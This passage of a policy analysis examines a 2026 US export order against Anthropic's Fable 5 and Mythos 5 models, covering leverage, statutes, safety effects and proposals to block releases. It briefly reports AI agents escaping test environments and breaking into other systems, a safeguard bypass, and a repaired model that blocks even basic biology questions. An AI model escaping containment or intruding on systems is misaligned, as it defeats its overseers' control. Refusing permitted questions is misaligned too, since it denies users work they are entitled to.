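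Most sanctions target countries, which can survive for decades with a damaged economy and sometimes retaliate, whereas a company can lose its customers to a competitor within weeks. The 2.7-year average for recent sanctions is therefore a poor guide to how long an export order against a developer will last. The finding about clear conditions should apply better to developers, because it concerns how the two sides reach a settlement. Lutnick's letter of June 12 set no such conditions, which may have lengthened the shutdown.

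The sanctions data also miss threats that worked. If a target gives way before the government acts, there may be no sanction to record. Similarly, an AI developer that quietly delays a model after a phone call does not appear in any count of export orders.

### What an early end does to leverage

A company that expects a ban to end soon has less reason to make a slow or expensive change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer loses $5 million for each day its model is offline and expects the ban to last 20 days if it does nothing. It can add a filter, which takes 10 days and costs $30 million, or retrain the model, which takes 90 days and costs $300 million.

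| | Filter | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Days of ban avoided | 10 | 0 |
| Losses avoided | $50 million | $0 |
| Cost of the change | $30 million | $300 million |
| Worth making if the ban would otherwise last more than | 16 days | 150 days |

A change is worth making if it costs less than the daily loss multiplied by the days of ban it avoids. The filter would be ready after 10 days and avoid the last 10 days of the ban, which would save more than the filter costs. Retraining would not be ready until long after the ban had ended. It would be worthwhile only if the developer expected a ban of more than 150 days, because the work would take 90 days and recovering its cost would take another 60.

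The government could instead lift the ban as soon as the developer promised to retrain. The developer would save up to $100 million by promising, but once the model was back on sale, the developer would keep its word only if it feared another ban. If a second ban would last 200 days, breaking the promise would risk a loss of $1 billion. Retraining would cost $300 million, so the developer would need to think a second ban at least 30% likely before going ahead. The key-recovery bargain of 1996 failed for much the same reason, as companies came to doubt that the government would withdraw their export permission.

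The example leaves out reputation, lawsuits and customers who never come back, all of which make a ban more damaging. The example also depends on how long the company thinks the ban would last if it refused to change anything. The June order lasted 18 days, but that is poor evidence because Anthropic made changes. Synopsys and Nvidia are better guides because they got relief after 34 and 96 days, respectively, without changing how their products worked, although their restrictions were tied to trade talks unrelated to safety.

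A short ban can still be effective. The Global Observatory's *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014) reports that shorter sanctions are often more effective, perhaps because targets willing to comply do so quickly. The example fits this, since the developer accepts the filter at once. This kind of leverage works well for getting quick repairs, but much less well for getting a company to change how it trains its models.

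### Measures that rest on statute

Developers have more reason to spend money on changes that take a long time to make when a law requires those changes, because they can expect the requirement to last. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and has already been in force longer than any measure in the table aimed at one company. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

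New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

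A president cannot revoke these state laws. The state legislature can repeal them, a court can strike them down, or Congress can override them. But they require less than the June order did, and their fines are small. In the invented example, the developer would not add even the $30 million filter to avoid a $1 million fine. The laws have more effect where compliance costs little, or where a published framework or incident report would alarm customers and investors.

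The European Union's AI Act is a statute with much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

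The Commission cannot repeal the Act by itself, but it can decide not to use its powers. A statute can therefore go unenforced, as the Diffusion Rule did, although the next commissioners could start enforcing it without new legislation.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would give controls on chips or models the same protection from a change of mind at the White House. Besides the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, most of them concern chips:

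- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2.
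- The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would make Commerce refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The fines would add up for as long as a developer refused, like the losses from an export ban, but an official could not waive the testing requirement in return for a trade concession.

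None of these bills appears to have become law, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if enacted, the SAFE Chips Act's ban would end after 30 months, which is six months longer than the key-recovery conditions lasted.

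## Whether these measures make AI development safer

A measure makes AI development safer if it lowers the chance of serious harm compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how events would have gone if Commerce Secretary Lutnick had not sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could include better safeguards, earlier testing by officials, or fewer incidents caused by models. These changes count in a measure's favour only if they would not have happened anyway. A delay or a promise could lead to a safety gain but is not one in itself.

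### Acting before harm

Supporters of the June order point first to its speed. Anthropic's two models were offline about nine hours after the government's first call, and no legislature or ordinary regulator acts that fast. The export lawyer Loveless thought a sweeping suspension was the cautious choice for this reason. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning that a model's safeguards had failed. But he criticises the procedure for its secrecy, its 90-minute deadline and the failure to notify allies.

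Acting quickly prevents harm only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, accepts that an export control can gain time, but he thinks the dangerous abilities had already spread beyond one company. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

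The security experts who signed the open letter against the order said that GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. But their organiser, Alex Stamos, said that only the Mythos models could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The government therefore has a better case for restricting Mythos 5 than Fable 5, unless the bypass unlocked Mythos-level abilities in Fable 5, as officials claimed. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. If they were right, the shutdown prevented little harm.

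That judgement benefits from hindsight. On the afternoon of June 12, officials had a warning from one of Anthropic's largest investors and no quick way to check it. A pause of a few days for testing would have been easy to defend, but Lutnick's order had no end date.

### The only binding tool

Christakis also looked for another law that could have been used to take the models down immediately, and found none as ready to use as export control. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. This is a good reason to use export law in an emergency.

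The government had fewer tools partly by its own choice. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the Trump administration had scrapped the Biden-era scheme for collecting developers' red-team results. Those reports probably would not have revealed the bypass that Amazon found after the launch, but they would have given officials and developers a routine way to discuss a model's dangers before anyone had to shut it down.

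The lack of a law also doesn't show that officials used the substitute well. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June letter as the preclearance regime that Trump's June 2 order had disclaimed, with even less process. The newsletter Transformer supports letting governments stop truly dangerous releases, but its article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order "the worst version" of a licensing system.

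### Fixes from unwilling companies

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made the plainest case for compulsion. Rozenshtein quotes him accusing Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Lutnick thought the pressure had worked. In September he said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

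The new classifier on Fable 5 is the clearest product change that followed from government pressure. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*), so the fix got an outside check that a routine update might not have had.

But Anthropic denies ever refusing to fix the flaw, and it would probably have released some fix without an order. The pressure may have made that fix faster and stricter than the company would have chosen. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained Fable 5 was worse after its return because it limited coding more and blocked even basic biology questions. Amazon's report concerned hacking, so the new classifier may not explain the complaints about biology.

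### Moving other companies by threat

A threat can influence companies that never receive a letter. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June order told Axios. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits this prediction.

The delay may have improved GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own model. Human testers were to continue for another two weeks before the general release, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). This extra testing could catch a serious flaw, but OpenAI may have planned it before the government asked for a limited launch.

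Roytburg and Nolan quote two critics of this kind of influence. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, says it has no consistent rules. A company that fears receiving a letter will try to please officials, which makes AI safer only if officials ask for the right things.

### When a report can trigger a ban

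After Amazon's researchers found a flaw and their chief executive told the government, a company in which Amazon had invested billions lost its best product for weeks. The next tester to find a flaw may tell only the developer, or nobody. A competitor has the opposite incentive, since reporting a flaw to the government might take a rival's model off the market.

Anthropic faces a similar problem under its settlement. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change. Each notice could therefore give him a reason to reimpose them, which encourages the company to interpret "significant" narrowly. A rule protecting companies from a ban while they fix flaws they reported promptly would reduce this problem.

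No public evidence shows that companies have become less willing to disclose flaws, and Anthropic has opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks. But a deliberately withheld flaw would not appear in any public record, so reduced disclosure remains a plausible risk that nobody has measured.

Security experts also feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders need. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, said that no new frontier model could be developed or released if this was the administration's best take. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public and said the model's largest gains were in cybersecurity. That counts against the prediction. But OpenAI had built the model before the order, so models designed since June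 are a better test.

### No standard and a single target

Nobody outside the government knows what finding would have kept Fable 5 on sale. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless", and R Street objects that the government can use a power with no published criteria against any developer that becomes inconvenient. The lack of published criteria is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because a developer cannot build to a standard it has never seen.

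Officials have good reasons to keep their test questions secret, but those reasons do not justify withholding the basis for an order from the company that has to fix the problem, which Anthropic says they did.

Lutnick's order also applied to only one developer. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic had put unusually strict limits on Fable 5 and had itself drawn attention to Mythos's dangers. If the developer that warns the public most loudly loses its product, other developers may disclose less about the dangers of their own models.

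The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against pure favouritism, because it shows that officials worried about other developers' models too. But officials treated Anthropic much more harshly, and politics may have helped it recover. In September its co-founder Tom Brown appeared beside Lutnick at a G20 ministers' meeting and praised a Trump post about data centres. This makes it harder to know what "back on the right side" meant, though companies often flatter governments and the praise doesn't show that the safeguards were bad.

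A few people welcomed the order because it might slow AI down. One comment in the LessWrong thread *philipreal's Shortform* invited anyone who wanted "regulation and slowdown" to celebrate, perhaps half-jokingly. An 18-day ban on one company's models is unlikely to slow the industry much, since customers can switch to competitors, who can keep training.

### Using the same power to remove safeguards

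The Pentagon had already threatened a ban to try to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Export law would not prevent a similar attempt. The government traded away its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip for magnets, and it could likewise offer a developer a licence in return for weakening a safeguard.

The two aims can conflict. Three days after the June 2 order, the administration released a national-security memorandum telling agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during an operation. But a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a military model might then have to wait for permission to repair it.

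Just Security notes that a week later the government made Anthropic treat allied governments in a way that the memorandum says no supplier should be able to treat the United States.

Elected leaders will not necessarily favour safety, though the Pentagon may be right that they should make such decisions. In 2026, the same administration pushed Anthropic both towards and away from safety within four months.

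### Nationality and danger

Christakis objects that Lutnick's order barred a French engineer defending a hospital from using Fable 5, but not an American cybercriminal. Christakis also quotes a former US official who found it "absurd" that Washington would let advanced chips go to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model. R Street adds that the rule would be hard to enforce on any online service, because people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location.

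Christakis thinks the nationality rule was a by-product of the legal tool and not the government's aim, since officials had first asked for a complete withdrawal. This is a good answer to Europeans who saw the order as an attack on them, and it means nationality made no difference to ordinary customers during the shutdown.

The export controls kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for 14 days. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, wrote that keeping the controls would be like telling Anthropic to stop developing future models, because these employees are so important to the work (*What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The company does not seem to have published an estimate of the work it lost, some of which was presumably on safety.

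### What defenders and allies lost

Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox. Krikorian also reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. He gives these figures to show how useful the models are to defenders. They also suggest that a short shutdown harmed defenders less than he feared, because maintainers still had about 1,500 known flaws to work on while the models were offline. The loss was greater for anyone who used the models to write patches as well as find bugs. Nobody appears to have counted attacks that succeeded because defenders lacked access.

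*Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been able to use Mythos. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

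Two French politicians drew the same lesson. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were inadequate. Christakis and Shamir disagree, arguing that European banks and hospitals need strong models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

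Shamir expected the immediate harm to Europe to be small, because access would probably return and GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work in the meantime. Fable 5 was available again 12 days after he published this. He thought the lasting effect might be political, because losing access could push Europe to build its own AI and bargain for access to American models.

The calls for independence are well documented, but independence is still only a prediction. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and Shamir notes that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Any European government would struggle to find that much money. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyberdefence, which would replace one American supplier with another.

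### Customers and Chinese open models

Several analysts predicted that the shutdown would drive customers to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese developer Z.ai advertised its models as ones that nobody could withdraw. Its shares rose more than 30% on the first trading day after the order, but it had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which may explain some of the rise.

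If some customers did switch to models they can download, safety could suffer, because users can train the safeguards out of those models and no government can switch them off. The order would then have worked against its aim of keeping dangerous abilities under control.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, suggest that the shift began before the order. Gordon reports that the order came on a Friday evening and that Chinese companies already had the four most-used models on the service that week. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that Chinese open models began to grow in March, when they had a small share of usage. Their share has since passed 50%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models and prices, so its figures are weak evidence about large companies with long contracts.

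Price better explains American businesses' interest in Chinese models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, about a fourteenth as much. OpenRouter's analysts estimate that Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper than leading American ones (cited in Fortune, 2026). *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more American businesses were looking at these models by late August. The shutdown gave them another reason to switch, but nobody has separated its effect from that of price.

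### How much safety the pressure bought

Government testing before release is an improvement, but the main testing agreements predate the June measures. The May 2026 agreements already allowed testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The June pressure probably led to more testing, since Anthropic promised expanded access and OpenAI held back a launch while CAISI ran more tests.

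The August framework may also have made the process more orderly. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and leaks by insiders, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Clear rules would make developers more willing to hand over unreleased models. But no published result shows that the reviews have found a danger the developers had missed.

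There is no sign that incidents have declined. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) notes that the White House held its August meeting after several cases in which models had apparently gone rogue. Developers disclosed more cases afterwards. These disclosures don't prove that the measures failed, because some incidents began before June and companies may have become more open about them.

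The incidents suggest that officials focused on only part of the danger. The June order was about people getting past a public model's safeguards, while most of the known incidents involved models that broke into other systems during tests. A ban on foreign customers would not have prevented those incidents.

The gains that can be traced to pressure with some confidence are therefore small: a stricter filter against one technique, an outside check of that filter, and perhaps a few weeks of extra testing. The harm was also mostly temporary, apart from the damage to trust, which is hard to measure. On this evidence, the June order was a clumsy way to get a modest fix. It would look much better if the government published proof that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities.

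### A statutory power to block releases

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government stop unsafe models. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Outside experts would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

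Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. The framework is more tentative about blocking than Amodei was, and lists options lawmakers could combine. The table compares the strictest limits on official power among those options with the June order.

| Question | June order | Anthropic's options |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | One named developer | Every developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
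| What allows officials to act? | Their own view of the risk | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| How long can an emergency measure last? | "Until further notice" | A set period, unless a court upholds it |
| Must officials treat similar models alike? | No | Yes |
| Can the developer go to court? | On narrow grounds | Yes, through a fast review |

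Under the strictest version, the agency could not have acted on Amazon's report alone, because evaluators must have no financial interest in the developer and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. Officials would first have needed a qualified evaluator to confirm that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. This requirement would have protected Anthropic from a false alarm, but it could have left a dangerous model online for days if the alarm was real. A good law would therefore need to let officials impose a short pause while the evaluator worked.

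A time limit would make such a pause harder to abuse. Suppose the law allowed 14 days, a figure the framework does not give. The government would have had to defend the June order before a judge by June 26, the day Lutnick first relaxed it. A developer with a strong case could refuse concessions and wait for the hearing, while one with a weak case would have reason to settle. But a developer might also delay a necessary repair, hoping the government would miss its deadline.

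Other critics of the June order want some of the same protections. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Defense One (2026) reports that the security experts' open letter called for democratic rule-making and for "appropriate time given to remediate" a problem. Representative Sam Liccardo had argued in May, in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, for a law to bring order to the administration's shifting policies.

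OpenAI made a weaker proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The independent evaluator it proposed could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Such an evaluator is less likely to be captured by politicians, and its findings could still embarrass a developer. But it could not stop a company willing to accept the embarrassment, which is the case that most worries supporters of the June order.

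Anthropic has an interest in the rules it proposes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, and said the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The revenue and spending thresholds partly weaken the accusation because they spare small competitors. However, a large competitor new to the field would have to build a testing department, which Anthropic already has.

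A law would also not stop the government from using its other powers to weaken safeguards. Even if Congress limited the new agency to the four dangers, the Pentagon could still threaten to exclude a supplier, and BIS could still send letters. To make the statutory process the normal route, Congress would also have to restrict the use of export law against American developers' hosted models.

Independent review depends on outside evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of them does not yet exist. In its framework, Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators, rating their work and assigning the best ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. Developers would have six months after the law passed to start using an evaluator, so even if Congress acted in January 2027, the first required reviews might not begin until July.
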